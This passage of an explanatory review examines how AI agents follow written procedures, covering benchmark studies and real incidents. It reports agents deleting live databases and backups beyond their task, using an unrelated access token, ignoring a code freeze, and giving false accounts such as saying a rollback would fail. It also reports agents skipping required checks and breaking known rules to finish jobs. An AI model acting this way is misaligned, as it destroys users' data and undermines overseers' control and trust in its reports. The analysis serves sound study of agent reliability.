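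Bradner also warned authors to use the keywords sparingly, and not to impose a particular method where others would work. Writing "You MUST call" in every step goes against that advice, though companies have a good reason to do it when they need proof that a check took place. But if every step in the refund procedure is a MUST, the keyword no longer shows that the supervisor's permission matters more than the email to the customer.

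Bradner also asked authors to explain the security consequences of ignoring a requirement, because most readers "will not have had the benefit of the experience and discussion" behind it. Steps that seem redundant need a similar explanation. The refund shop could explain its second lookup by writing, "Check the returns log again, because the warehouse may have found damage while you waited for permission."

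The keywords are already used outside research. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* describes an open-source format for agent procedures that uses the keywords in every step.

### How much the rewriting helped

In a preliminary study, Schabert and Peters gave DeepSeek V3.2 the same tasks under four conditions. The table shows averages over 12 procedures.

| What the agent received | Task success rate | Grounded success rate | Share of correct answers that were ungrounded |
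|---|---|---|---|
| Plain procedure | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.3% |
| Plain procedure and a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% | 0.4% |
| Rewritten procedure | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.1% |
| Rewritten procedure, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

The list of tools hardly helped, perhaps because the agent could already see the tools' descriptions. Rewriting the procedures raised the task success rate by 21.8 percentage points. Schabert and Peters didn't test the added tool names, thresholds and unusual cases separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

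About 4 of the 21.8 points came from correct answers that the agent reached without calling at least half of the required tools. Schabert and Peters explain that a more explicit procedure makes it easier to infer the answer without calling the tools. Suppose a customer writes that her lamp arrived on 1 March and that the shop received it back on 10 March. An agent that knows the exact 30-day rule can approve the refund from her email alone. It will usually be right, but it will also refund customers who never sent anything back.

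Two features of the study make the gain hard to interpret. First, the rewritten procedures contain more information as well as clearer wording. The 21.8-point gain therefore measures the effect of completing a procedure, not of expressing the same rules better. An organisation may not care about the difference, but it affects the work involved, because an editor can improve the wording without help but needs someone who knows a missing threshold to supply it.

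Second, Schabert and Peters corrected the rewritten procedures using some of the tasks on which they later tested them. Pilot runs and an automated checker revealed wrong tool names, conflicts between tools and their descriptions, and faulty branches in four procedures. They fixed these and reran all the tasks for those procedures. They acknowledge that the corrections may suit these tasks in particular and that a separate set would have been better. A company's procedure would face new cases, so the gain there could be smaller.

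### One step at a time

A harness can give the agent one step at a time instead of putting the whole procedure in the prompt. sop-mcp's *An MCP server for guiding users through Standard Operating Procedures* documents software that does this with a tool called run_sop (Schabert and Peters use the same name for their tool). The agent calls the tool with the procedure's name and receives step 1. After carrying out that step, the agent calls the tool again with the step number and a written result, and receives step 2. The written results form a record of the run.

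Because sop-mcp moves on when the agent reports a result, an agent could write "log checked" without opening the log. A harness could prevent that by checking the agent's tool calls for the lookup before it releases the next step. sop-mcp also has a tool for reading the whole procedure in advance, which a company would have to remove to keep agents from looking ahead.

In their main experiment, Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials with four models and 13 procedures. The agents received the rewritten procedure either whole or one step at a time. In the table, adherence is the share of trials in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools. All the figures exclude video annotation, which branches too much for this measure.

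| Model | Adherence, whole → steps | Grounded success rate, whole → steps | Change in task success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

Adherence rose for every model, and it rose most for Ministral, by far the smallest model. Ministral's grounded success rate also rose, but about two-thirds of that gain came from a fall in ungrounded correct answers. The 2.3-point rise in its task success rate could be due to chance. The three larger models got slightly fewer answers right than with the whole procedure.

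The improvement in adherence also depends on the threshold. If a trial counts only when the agent calls every expected tool, adherence falls from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Schabert and Peters found no neutral way to apply this stricter test, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. They could work out a list from correct runs, but each delivery method looked worse when the list came from the other method's runs.

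Giving the larger models one step at a time made them more predictable. GLM 5 used six different sequences of tool calls when it was given the whole dangerous-goods procedure, and one when it was given single steps. But Ministral's sequences became more varied, even though it skipped fewer checks.

### Correct answers without the checks

The difference between the two methods was clearest on Know Your Business, the procedure for vetting a company. With the whole procedure, 31–49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded, meaning that the agent had run fewer than half of the required checks. Schabert and Peters write in their introduction that the agents ran none of the checks in these cases, but by this measure some may have run a few.

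Step-by-step delivery nearly eliminated such answers, with different results for different models. Each model attempted 90 tasks.

| Model | Whole procedure: grounded + ungrounded correct answers | One step at a time: grounded + ungrounded correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 28 + 22 = 50 | 36 + 3 = 39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 + 36 = 73 | 35 + 0 = 35 |
| GLM 5 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 50 + 0 = 50 |
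| Kimi K2.5 | 37 + 34 = 71 | 54 + 0 = 54 |

Kimi K2.5 gained 17 grounded answers and lost 34 ungrounded ones. DeepSeek V3.2 lost its 36 ungrounded answers and gained no grounded ones, so its total fell by more than half. Making an agent run the checks doesn't ensure that it will interpret the results correctly.

DeepSeek V3.2 lost 36 ungrounded answers, and whether that matters depends on what the procedure is for. A bank that has to show a regulator that it screened each company couldn't have used those answers. If only the decision matters, the whole procedure did better on this test, though a shortcut that works on the benchmark's data could fail with an applicant who lies.

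### Procedures with many branches

Giving agents the procedure one step at a time raised the four models' average grounded success rate by 39.8 percentage points on traffic spoofing and 13.3 on patient intake. In both procedures, agents given the whole text at once had often skipped the required tools. Step-by-step delivery lowered the average rate by 14.0 points on the harder referral abuse procedure and 21.6 on video classification.

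Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the agent's inability to look ahead in a procedure with many branches. For example, an agent that counts warning signs in one step may not record a detail it will need ten steps later to choose a penalty. They didn't test this explanation separately.

The measurement may partly explain the loss on video classification. For that procedure and customer service, the list of expected tools came from correct runs in which the agent had the whole text, which favours giving it the whole text. When these two procedures are excluded, step-by-step delivery raises DeepSeek V3.2's grounded success rate by 5.0 points instead of 0.4. The referral abuse result doesn't have this problem, so step-by-step delivery probably does work less well for long, branching procedures. Schabert and Peters suggest having the server choose the next step from the tools' results,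 but they haven't tested this.

They also never gave an agent the plain procedure one step at a time, so the benefit of short steps without rewriting is unknown. The step-by-step agents received advice that the other agents didn't, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success.

### A wrong rule, followed exactly

An agent that follows a procedure closely will also follow its mistakes. In pilot runs of the customer service procedure, the success rate was 14 percentage points lower when the agent received the steps one at a time than when it received the whole text. Two steps were for deciding whether a complaint was resolved or needed escalating. The step records showed that the agent reached the conditions for escalation first, so it escalated complaints that it should have marked as resolved.

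Another agent read the records and put the test for "resolved" first, which took less than a minute and reduced the gap to 4 points. Without records of each step, someone would have had to search hundreds of conversations to find the fault.

A company would find the repair harder. The benchmark's answer key showed that the order was wrong. A company without an answer key would see only that its agent escalated a lot of complaints, as the procedure required. Somebody who knows the work would have to decide whether the rule was a mistake. An agent that edits the rules itself could remove an escalation that the company wants.

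### Turning a procedure into a program

*Structuring the Unstructured* (Giroh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further by turning the procedure into code. Its system, SYNTACT, uses language models in three stages.

**The Clarifier** looks for gaps by having a model read the procedure 10 times and write questions each time. The system groups near-duplicates, keeps one question from each group and discards any that seem irrelevant. It then searches the company's internal documents for answers. If it finds none, it either makes an assumption or asks a person.

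The Planner matches each task to an available tool, works out what inputs the procedure needs and drafts a Python program. A second agent checks the draft against the procedure. The Planner then converts the program into pseudocode in which each line is a single action, condition or loop.

The Implementor turns each line into a tool call, a piece of code or, where a step needs judgement, a prompt for a language model. It keeps a list of the data available at each point, so a line can't refer to data that doesn't exist yet.

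Giroh and colleagues give the example of a procedure for deciding whether a film is suitable for children. In the clear version, a person reviews the case if the film's rating is above 8.5 on IMDb and above 60% on Rotten Tomatoes. In the ambiguous version, the ratings only have to be "high". The Clarifier's published questions cover what counts as high, how many trailer views should trigger a review, which field of the ticket contains the film's name, and what answers a reviewer can give. The ambiguous version also requires a comment when both sites suggest the film is unsuitable but no longer specifies what the comment should say, and the published questions don't cover this gap.

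Letting the Clarifier make an assumption is risky here. If it finds no answer and sets the IMDb threshold at 8.0, a film with ratings of 8.2 and 90% will go to a reviewer every time, even though the author wanted reviews only above 8.5. But the assumption appears in one line of code, where someone can find and correct it, whereas an agent that guesses again on each run may use 8.0 one day and 9.0 the next.

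Giroh and colleagues tested SYNTACT on procedures from SOP-Bench and on altered versions of real procedures. They measured accuracy as the average share of test cases that the finished program handled correctly.

| System | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTACT | 88.4% | 929 seconds |
| Without the Clarifier | 80.1% | 715 seconds |
| Without the Planner | 77.4% | 601 seconds |
| Without the Implementor | 48.1% | 530 seconds |
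| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning, prompted directly | 20.8% | 212 seconds |

Removing the Implementor hurt performance by far the most, so most of SYNTACT's advantage over a direct prompt seems to come from careful code generation, not from resolving ambiguity. The Clarifier added 8.3 percentage points, slightly less than the typical variation between runs of the same system.

The Clarifier helped more when the procedure had more gaps. Giroh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 shorten or delete steps, such as by removing the assignee and severity from an instruction to create a support ticket. With a quarter of the steps altered this way, accuracy was 76% with the Clarifier and 62% without it. The company's documents or staff could fill these artificial gaps, but a convention that nobody thinks to mention would be harder to recover.

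The results depend on only four complete workflows, which the researchers checked by hand to use as correct answers. In the abstract, the researchers report a significant reduction in inconsistency compared with direct prompts, but SYNTACT's accuracy varied by 9.6 percentage points between runs, more than for three of the four directly prompted models. This variation is small only relative to SYNTACT's much higher accuracy.

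SYNTACT was also less accurate on procedures longer than about 100 lines, and it can't read tables or images. The conversion takes 15 minutes, but a company only has to do it once and can then run the program on thousands of cases.

### What a detailed procedure costs

Adding detail makes a procedure longer but may not make it much more expensive to run. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, gave agents skills (packages of instructions) for 40 tasks, either as people had written them or shortened by up to 54%. The shorter versions saved no money. The skill was a small part of what the agent processed, and 95% of the input was repeated text, which the provider charges less for.

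Step-by-step delivery is more expensive because the agent resends the growing conversation to the model at every step. Schabert and Peters found that it multiplied the cost by 2.1 to 2.9, although they didn't use the discount for repeated text. Even so, Ministral cost $0.010 per trial when given one step at a time, less than half of what Kimi K2.5 cost when given the whole procedure.

The larger risk of a long document is that the model overlooks part of it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) used 60 requirements across three tasks and found that including all of a task's requirements in one prompt lowered performance. When requirements were left out, models often guessed them, but not consistently, and the guesses were more likely to fail after a model update. A procedure that relies on the agent's guesses may therefore stop working when the provider releases a new model.

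When a language model rewrites a procedure, it can lose details that the rewrite is supposed to preserve. In Xu and Wu's tests, the smaller model succeeded in 42.5% of runs with the original skills. The rate was 44.2% after a program deleted some sentences and kept the rest unchanged. When a language model restated the skills in short units, the rate fell to 37.5% with the units in plain text and to 29.2% with the same units under headings with priority labels.

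The fall from 42.5% to 29.2% narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. Xu and Wu attribute it to the restating, but the restated skills were also shorter than those the program cut, so they may simply have contained less. The result still fits Schabert and Peters' experience that keywords such as "priority" or MUST don't make up for missing content. Someone who knows the work should compare any model-written version with the original, line by line.

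Specific procedures also need more upkeep. Staff can still follow "Check the returns log" after the software changes, but a step that gives a tool's exact name and parameters becomes outdated when a developer renames the tool. Staff may also find the detailed version tedious to read. If the company keeps a short version for them and a long one for agents, someone has to update both whenever a limit rises. Nakayama and colleagues' separate store of contextual knowledge is one attempt to reduce this work.

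### When to fix the document

Rewriting a procedure to be more specific can help, but the evidence doesn't establish Schabert and Peters' claim that specificity is the bottleneck. Rewriting raised DeepSeek V3.2's grounded success rate by 17.8 percentage points. But with the same rewritten text, Kimi K2.5's rate was 24.5 points higher than Ministral's, so the choice of model mattered at least as much. On Know Your Business, even with the whole rewritten procedure, no model completed more than half of the tasks correctly and with the proper checks.

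Rewriting a procedure can supply information that a better model can't, such as the meaning of R2 or a permission rule that the agent would never think to ask about. Its main limitation is that the author, rather than the agent, has to notice the gap. An author who has always asked the supervisor about expensive refunds may not realise that the procedure leaves out this step. A newcomer who tries to follow the text, or a model that lists questions about it as the Clarifier does, may be more likely to notice what the author takes for granted.

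The value of a repair also depends on how often the step comes up and what a mistake costs. In the earlier refund example, guessing cost the shop an expected $2 for each lamp and $20 for each coffee machine. If finding and writing down a missing rule takes $50 of staff time, the rule about delivery charges pays for itself after 25 lamp refunds, and the permission rule after three coffee machine refunds. If a task comes up only twice a year and mistakes do little harm, the shop could reasonably leave the procedure vague and have the agent ask.

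## Incidents in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, mistakes damaged only test systems. Incidents at real companies show the harm such mistakes can do, but nobody repeats the task with clearer wording to see whether the agent still fails, and the exact request is often missing from the record. The best-documented cases involve agents that deleted live data while doing software work. None of the cases below involved a standard operating procedure, but each raises the question of whether the text or the agent was at fault.

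### PocketOS: a deletion nobody requested

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, it lost the live production database its customers depend on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says an agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor harness.

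The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also permitted deletions. A single command erased the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

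Crane meant the work to stay in staging. Ji and colleagues, who based UnderSpecBench's tasks partly on incidents, write that this limit "was not enforced in the instruction". The AI Incident Database summary they cite mentions a staging task and a broad token but not the wording of the request. Crane doesn't quote the request either, so it is only an inference that a gap in the request led to the deletion. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

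The agent did have some written rules. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it quoted one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule doesn't literally cover storage at a hosting company. A sensible reader would extend it to storage, because losing a database is worse than losing a version of some code, but the rule doesn't state this. The agent also seems to have quoted a rule against guessing, which does apply, but an agent can follow it only if it recognises that it is guessing.

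In the same reply, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, an instruction to work only in staging might not have stopped it. The agent would have needed to check which environment the volume belonged to. Its use of the token is harder to blame on the instructions, since a careful employee wouldn't need a rule against using a password found in an unrelated file. On the available evidence, the agent was mainly at fault, and a gap in the instructions may have contributed.

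### Replit: an order to change nothing

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports, based on his posts, that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", an order to leave the live system unchanged. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* adds that the agent had kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

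A "code freeze" alone might not cover data, but an "action freeze" does. If Lemkin's account is right, his instruction was explicit and the agent disobeyed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". He also said that Replit was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, which suggests that the freeze had depended on the agent obeying a written instruction.

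The system's setup also misled the customer, SaaStr, which says it never realised that the preview and live versions of its app shared one database. An agent that treated the preview data as disposable would have destroyed the live data too, even if it had followed a rule to "test only in the preview".

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with Replit's rollback feature, but he recovered it anyway. As The Stack points out, Replit had already documented that a rollback reverses database changes. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If those documents covered rollbacks, the wrong answer came from missing information, although the agent could have said that it didn't know. The incident may therefore combine two kinds of failure, and rewriting the freeze order would have addressed neither.

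### Claude Code: clear limits in a confusing system

The engineer Alexey Grigorev described a third case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists what already exists. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of existing systems.

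He stopped it and told the agent to work out which items were new and which belonged to production, because he wanted to delete only the duplicates. He then gave the agent an archive from the old computer to help with the comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one, so Terraform's list now included the production system of his online course platform.

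The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent continue. The command deleted everything on the list, including the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

The harmful ambiguity was in the agent's message to Grigorev, not in the request, which had a clear goal. He took "the resources" to mean the duplicates, but the command applied to everything in the old file. He could have refused, but he approved the deletion because the description was misleading. A list of what the command would delete might have alerted him, as a long list of new items had done an hour earlier.

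Grigorev blames himself for the incident, and he was partly at fault. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. But the agent was also partly at fault, because it had been asked to tell new items from old ones and then chose a command that didn't distinguish between them.

In September 2026, a developer also set a clear limit, telling Claude Code to correct and test copies of some files and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which draws on TechRadar's report. Ten tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test folder containing 614 Windows folders that were really links to the originals. It followed the links while clearing out the old copies and deleted 48,218 working files.

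The instruction was explicit, but the agent also needed to know that the folders were links. The developer may have known this without thinking to mention it. The agent could have checked, because Windows can mark such links in a directory listing, so the wording of the instruction was at most part of the cause. The evidence for this case is one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

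Other reported incidents involve vague requests, though the reports give less detail. Ji and colleagues cite a Futurism story about a man who asked Claude to "organize" his wife's computer and lost her family photos. "Organize" could mean sorting, renaming or removing files. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* describes Google's Gemini CLI destroying a product manager's files while trying to reorganise them. A reasonable person would not take either request as permission to destroy the files.

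### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

A model explains its actions the same way it produces any other text, by writing what plausibly follows from the conversation. If the commands it ran are still in its context, it can often report them correctly. It has no similar record of what made it choose them, so its account of its reasons, such as the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked, is a reconstruction. News reports nonetheless often treat an agent's apology as a confession, and Crane describes his agent's reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

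The wording of a question can also shape an agent's account of what it did. PC Gamer's *I destroyed months of your work in seconds* reports that the Replit agent first said the database appeared empty and that "something happened" to clear it. Lemkin then asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission, and it answered yes. The deletion was real, but the agent's answer adds little evidence, because a model may accept a suggestion whether or not it is true. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke says that Lemkin also asked the agent for an apology letter to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea.

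Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model can describe its own abilities differently in response to identical prompts. The Replit agent's statement about rollbacks was wrong, and Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

Other sources support only part of the PocketOS agent's reply. Railway confirms the deletion command, and Crane says the quoted rules match his project's rules and Cursor's published ones. The agent also says it violated "every principle" it was given, but the main rule it quotes covers only Git commands. Its claim that it thought the volume was a staging one is plausible, but its reply is the only evidence for this. The full request, the rules and a log of every tool call would be better evidence, and investigators could use them to test whether a sentence limiting the work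 to staging would have prevented the deletion.

### Access rights and backups

Each of these mistakes became costly because the agent could reach live data and, in most cases, the backups as well.

| Case | How the agent reached live data | What happened to the backups |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token for web addresses could also delete storage | Recent backups disappeared with the volume, but Railway later recovered the data |
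| Replit | The preview and live apps shared a database | Rollback worked, although the agent had said it wouldn't |
| Grigorev's course platform | One Terraform setup covered both projects | Automatic backups disappeared with the database, but Amazon found a copy and restored it 24 hours after the deletion |
| Test folder | Links led from the test folder to the originals | The agent also deleted the old file versions stored in Git |

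Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to do this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Both sides agree that the command took effect immediately. Users who made the same deletion on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, and the company has since added that delay to the route the agent used. Replit has also separated the databases, and according to its *Production databases*, a published app now gets its own database.

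These changes would have limited the damage without altering the instructions or the model. If the PocketOS agent's token had allowed it to manage only web addresses, the agent would have received an error message, and nobody outside the company would have heard about its mistake. The size of a loss is therefore a poor measure of how badly an agent misread its instructions.

Backups help most when the agent can't delete them. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a professor who in November 2026 asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

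### Why incidents can't show how often agents fail

These cases show that agents with ordinary tasks sometimes destroy valuable data, and that a single mistake can stop a small company's business for more than a day. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because the total number of tasks is unknown. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That would be about one case in 5,300 tasks if agents had carried out a million comparable tasks in that time, and one in 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. The true number of cases is also unknown, because companies may keep their failures private.

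Incident reports also can't show that vague instructions make damage more likely. That would require knowing how many agents received equally vague instructions and did no harm, and how often agents with clear instructions caused damage. Comparing agents with people would require similar figures for people. Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on the deletion of a production database at the software company GitLab in 2017, years before companies used language model agents for such work.

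Retelling an incident can also change its apparent cause. One report in the AI Incident Database describes the PocketOS rule as covering all destructive commands, although the quoted text covers only Git commands. An AI-generated summary on a monitoring site, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task", which Crane's post doesn't establish. The same site's entry on Lemkin's case, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), mentions "permanent data loss", although he got the data back. A researcher who counted causes from such summaries would therefore include some guesses.

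The companies involved may also disagree about whether AI was responsible. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal Amazon document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, and that someone later removed the reference. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that user error caused it. Both accounts can be partly true when an engineer lets an agent make a change and the system doesn't limit the damage.

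Public incident reports over-represent sudden, visible losses, which is their largest gap for organisations that give agents their office procedures. A deleted database stops the business within minutes, but a clinic may never discover that a bill went unpaid because its agent skipped an insurance check. To find such errors, an organisation would have to compare a random sample of finished cases, including those nobody complained about, with what the procedure's author intended.

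## How failures on explicit instructions differ

According to its user, the Replit agent deleted a database despite an explicit order to change nothing. Agents also break clear written rules in tests. These failures need different fixes from those caused by vague or missing steps, so an organisation needs to distinguish the two.

### Many clear rules at once

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 707 instructions built from 50 agent applications, 40 published on GitHub and 10 from industry. Each instruction combines an application's standing instructions with a user's request. The average instruction has 1,723 words and about 12 rules, such as which tools the model may use or how it must format its answer. The best model at following individual rules, o1-mini, followed 59.8% of them. No model followed every rule in more than 27.2% of the instructions.

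The second figure is low, but much higher than it would be if errors were spread evenly. A model with a 59.8% chance of following each of 12 rules would follow all of them only 0.598¹² ≈ 0.2% of the time. Failures must therefore be concentrated in some instructions. Length is one likely reason, since models almost never followed instructions of more than 6,000 words perfectly.

Conditional rules, such as "include a certain keyword if the answer is longer than 100 words", were the hardest to follow. o1-mini followed 37.5% of them. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the conditions so that the rules always applied, and ran the models again. In more than 30% of cases, the model now followed the rule, so it had probably misjudged whether the condition held. This share is approximate, because any change to a prompt can alter a model's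 answer. Some of the conditions may also have been unclear, since the instructions come from real applications.

These models are long out of date. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) tests newer agents, but it is a separate benchmark of everyday tasks, some of which require the agent to infer unstated instructions. It reports a top score of 0.645 for agents from December 2025, and *OneDayAgent* (2026) reports 0.821 on the same benchmark. These scores don't show how newer models would do on AgentIF.

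*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to newer models. It tested 12 of them on 256 explicit rules for coding agents, and the models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. Conditional rules were no longer the hardest. Models followed 79.7% of them, compared with 76.0% of plain commands and prohibitions.

Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points below its overall score on rules that go against what models usually do when they have no rule. The habits that fill gaps in a vague procedure can therefore also override a written rule. They can also hide failures, because an agent that would have run the tests anyway appears to obey an instruction to run them.

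The exact percentages in *Harness-IF* are uncertain because a language model judged most of the rules, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62.1% of a small sample.

### A required call that agents leave out

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) includes a simpler example. Its agents control household devices, among other things, and their instructions tell them to make sure a device is on before setting its colour, and to turn it on if it isn't. A user asks for the bathroom light to be orange. The correct sequence has three calls:

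1. Look up the user's devices, which shows that the light is device 12.
2. Turn on device 12.
3. Set device 12 to orange.

The agent makes the first and third calls but not the second, and the colour change fails. In conversations that required the power-on call, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 89.5%. The paper's remark that agents "consistently omit" the call is too strong, since both models usually made it. They could apply the rule but didn't do so reliably.

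The rule was one of many in a prompt of about 34,000 tokens, and extra text seems to make agents less accurate. When the researchers added sponsored entries and similar clutter to the tools' results, the average accuracy of ten models fell from 59.8% to 47.0%. (The paper describes this as a 27.3% drop, but it is 12.8 percentage points, or 21% of the original figure.) In one conversation, a user asked for details of the fifth and seventh recipes on a list, and the agent opened two sponsored recipes instead.

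### Right in isolation, wrong during a job

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examines 142 failed agent runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on jobs such as changing flights and managing medical records, and identifies the first step that failed in each.

In one run, an agent collected the handling times of all the relevant customer service cases but miscalculated their average. When Song and colleagues gave the model only the list of times, it consistently got the average right. Similarly, models broke an airline's rules on changing a booking during a job but applied them correctly in isolation. Those rules depend on the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership. The paper gives no success rates for these isolated trials.

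Song and colleagues attribute the failures to distraction by the rest of the text. But isolating a rule also removes the need to recognize when it applies. A question about the membership rule makes its relevance clear, whereas an agent halfway through a booking has to work that out itself. Researchers could separate these two explanations by keeping the whole conversation and adding a reminder of the rule just before the agent changes the booking. If the agent then follows the rule, the main problem is recognizing when it applies.

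As a remedy, Song and colleagues had the tools do common calculations and check some of the rules. Together with other changes to the tools, this raised success rates by an average of 7.0 percentage points on tasks they hadn't used to design the changes. The evidence that this helps is stronger for calculations than for rules. On the tasks they had used to design the changes, GPT-4.1's errors in processing tool results fell from 14 to 6, but its rule violations stayed at 4. These numbers are small, and the researchers counted only the first error in each run, so fixing an early mistake could expose a later violation.

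### A company handbook of up to 124 pages

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on explicit rules at the length of a real company policy. Each of its 65 office tasks comes with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, based on one that an expert adapted from real policies. The requests are short, such as a request to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. A program checks about 13 requirements per task, including that the agent did nothing the handbook forbids.

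In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts, and no other company's model exceeded 23.5%. The best score a month earlier was 21.9%, so newer models may do considerably better. Agents that failed had often done most of the job. Allowing one missed requirement raises Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%.

One handbook requires a manager's approval for any unresolved accounting item above $5,000. The approval message for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the message, which gave it every fact it needed to apply the rule, but it then confused the analyst with the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.

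Another handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one attempt, it searched for the required authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead with the dismissal.

Always following the handbook would not solve this. In a different task, the user says an email from the handbook's author overrides the handbook, so an agent that ignores the email fails. Agents have to work out who has the authority to change a rule.

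Panavas and colleagues conclude that models treat the handbook as one more source, whose influence fades as the job goes on. That may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't fit the attempt in which GPT-5.5 checked for authorisation just before acting. There, the agent seems to have considered the rule but given priority to the vice-president's order.

### Rules that agents read and still break

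*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of conflict with 97 scenarios in which the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a research grant, but the payment needs two signatures and has only one. The rule is either in the request itself or in an internal document that the request points to.

The 12 open-weight models broke the rule in an average of 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and 32.2% when it was in the document. In a second set of runs, the harness prompted the agents to keep going until the job was done and made them continue if they stopped early. The averages rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. With the rule in the document, rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

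Missing information can't explain these violations. In 98.3% of the document cases in the second set, a tool had returned the rule before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. When Gemma 4 12B handled the grant payment, it noted that the emergency route was only for payments that a bank had returned, then used it anyway. But it refused to pay when the user had stated the two-signature rule in the request.

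Part of the difference may arise because users who stated the rule also said which items it covered, while agents given the document had to work that out themselves. The rates of rule-breaking are also higher than they would be in ordinary work, where a task and its rules usually don't conflict. In AM-Bench, where agents could finish the tasks without breaking any rule, they followed every rule in 98.7% of runs with full instructions.

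### Comparing the two kinds of failure

| | Gap in the instruction | Failure on an explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The text doesn't settle which action the author intended | The agent overlooks, misapplies or overrides a rule it has |
| Typical error | A reasonable action that the author didn't want | A required step left out, or a rule set aside to finish the job |
| Repeated runs | The same error each time if one reading seems obvious, otherwise a mixture | A mixture if the agent slips occasionally, the same error each time if it always puts something else first |
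| Remedy | Supply the missing rule, method or definition | Give the agent less to handle at once, put the rule where it applies, or have a tool enforce it |

It is often unclear from the error alone whether the agent lacked a clear instruction or failed to follow one. An agent may skip the second insurance check because the procedure leaves unclear whether it matters, or skip the power-on call although the instructions require it. In *Harness-IF*, 77.1% of failures were omissions, mainly because most of the rules required an action. Models broke 23.8% of those rules and 20.8% of the rules that forbade or limited something.

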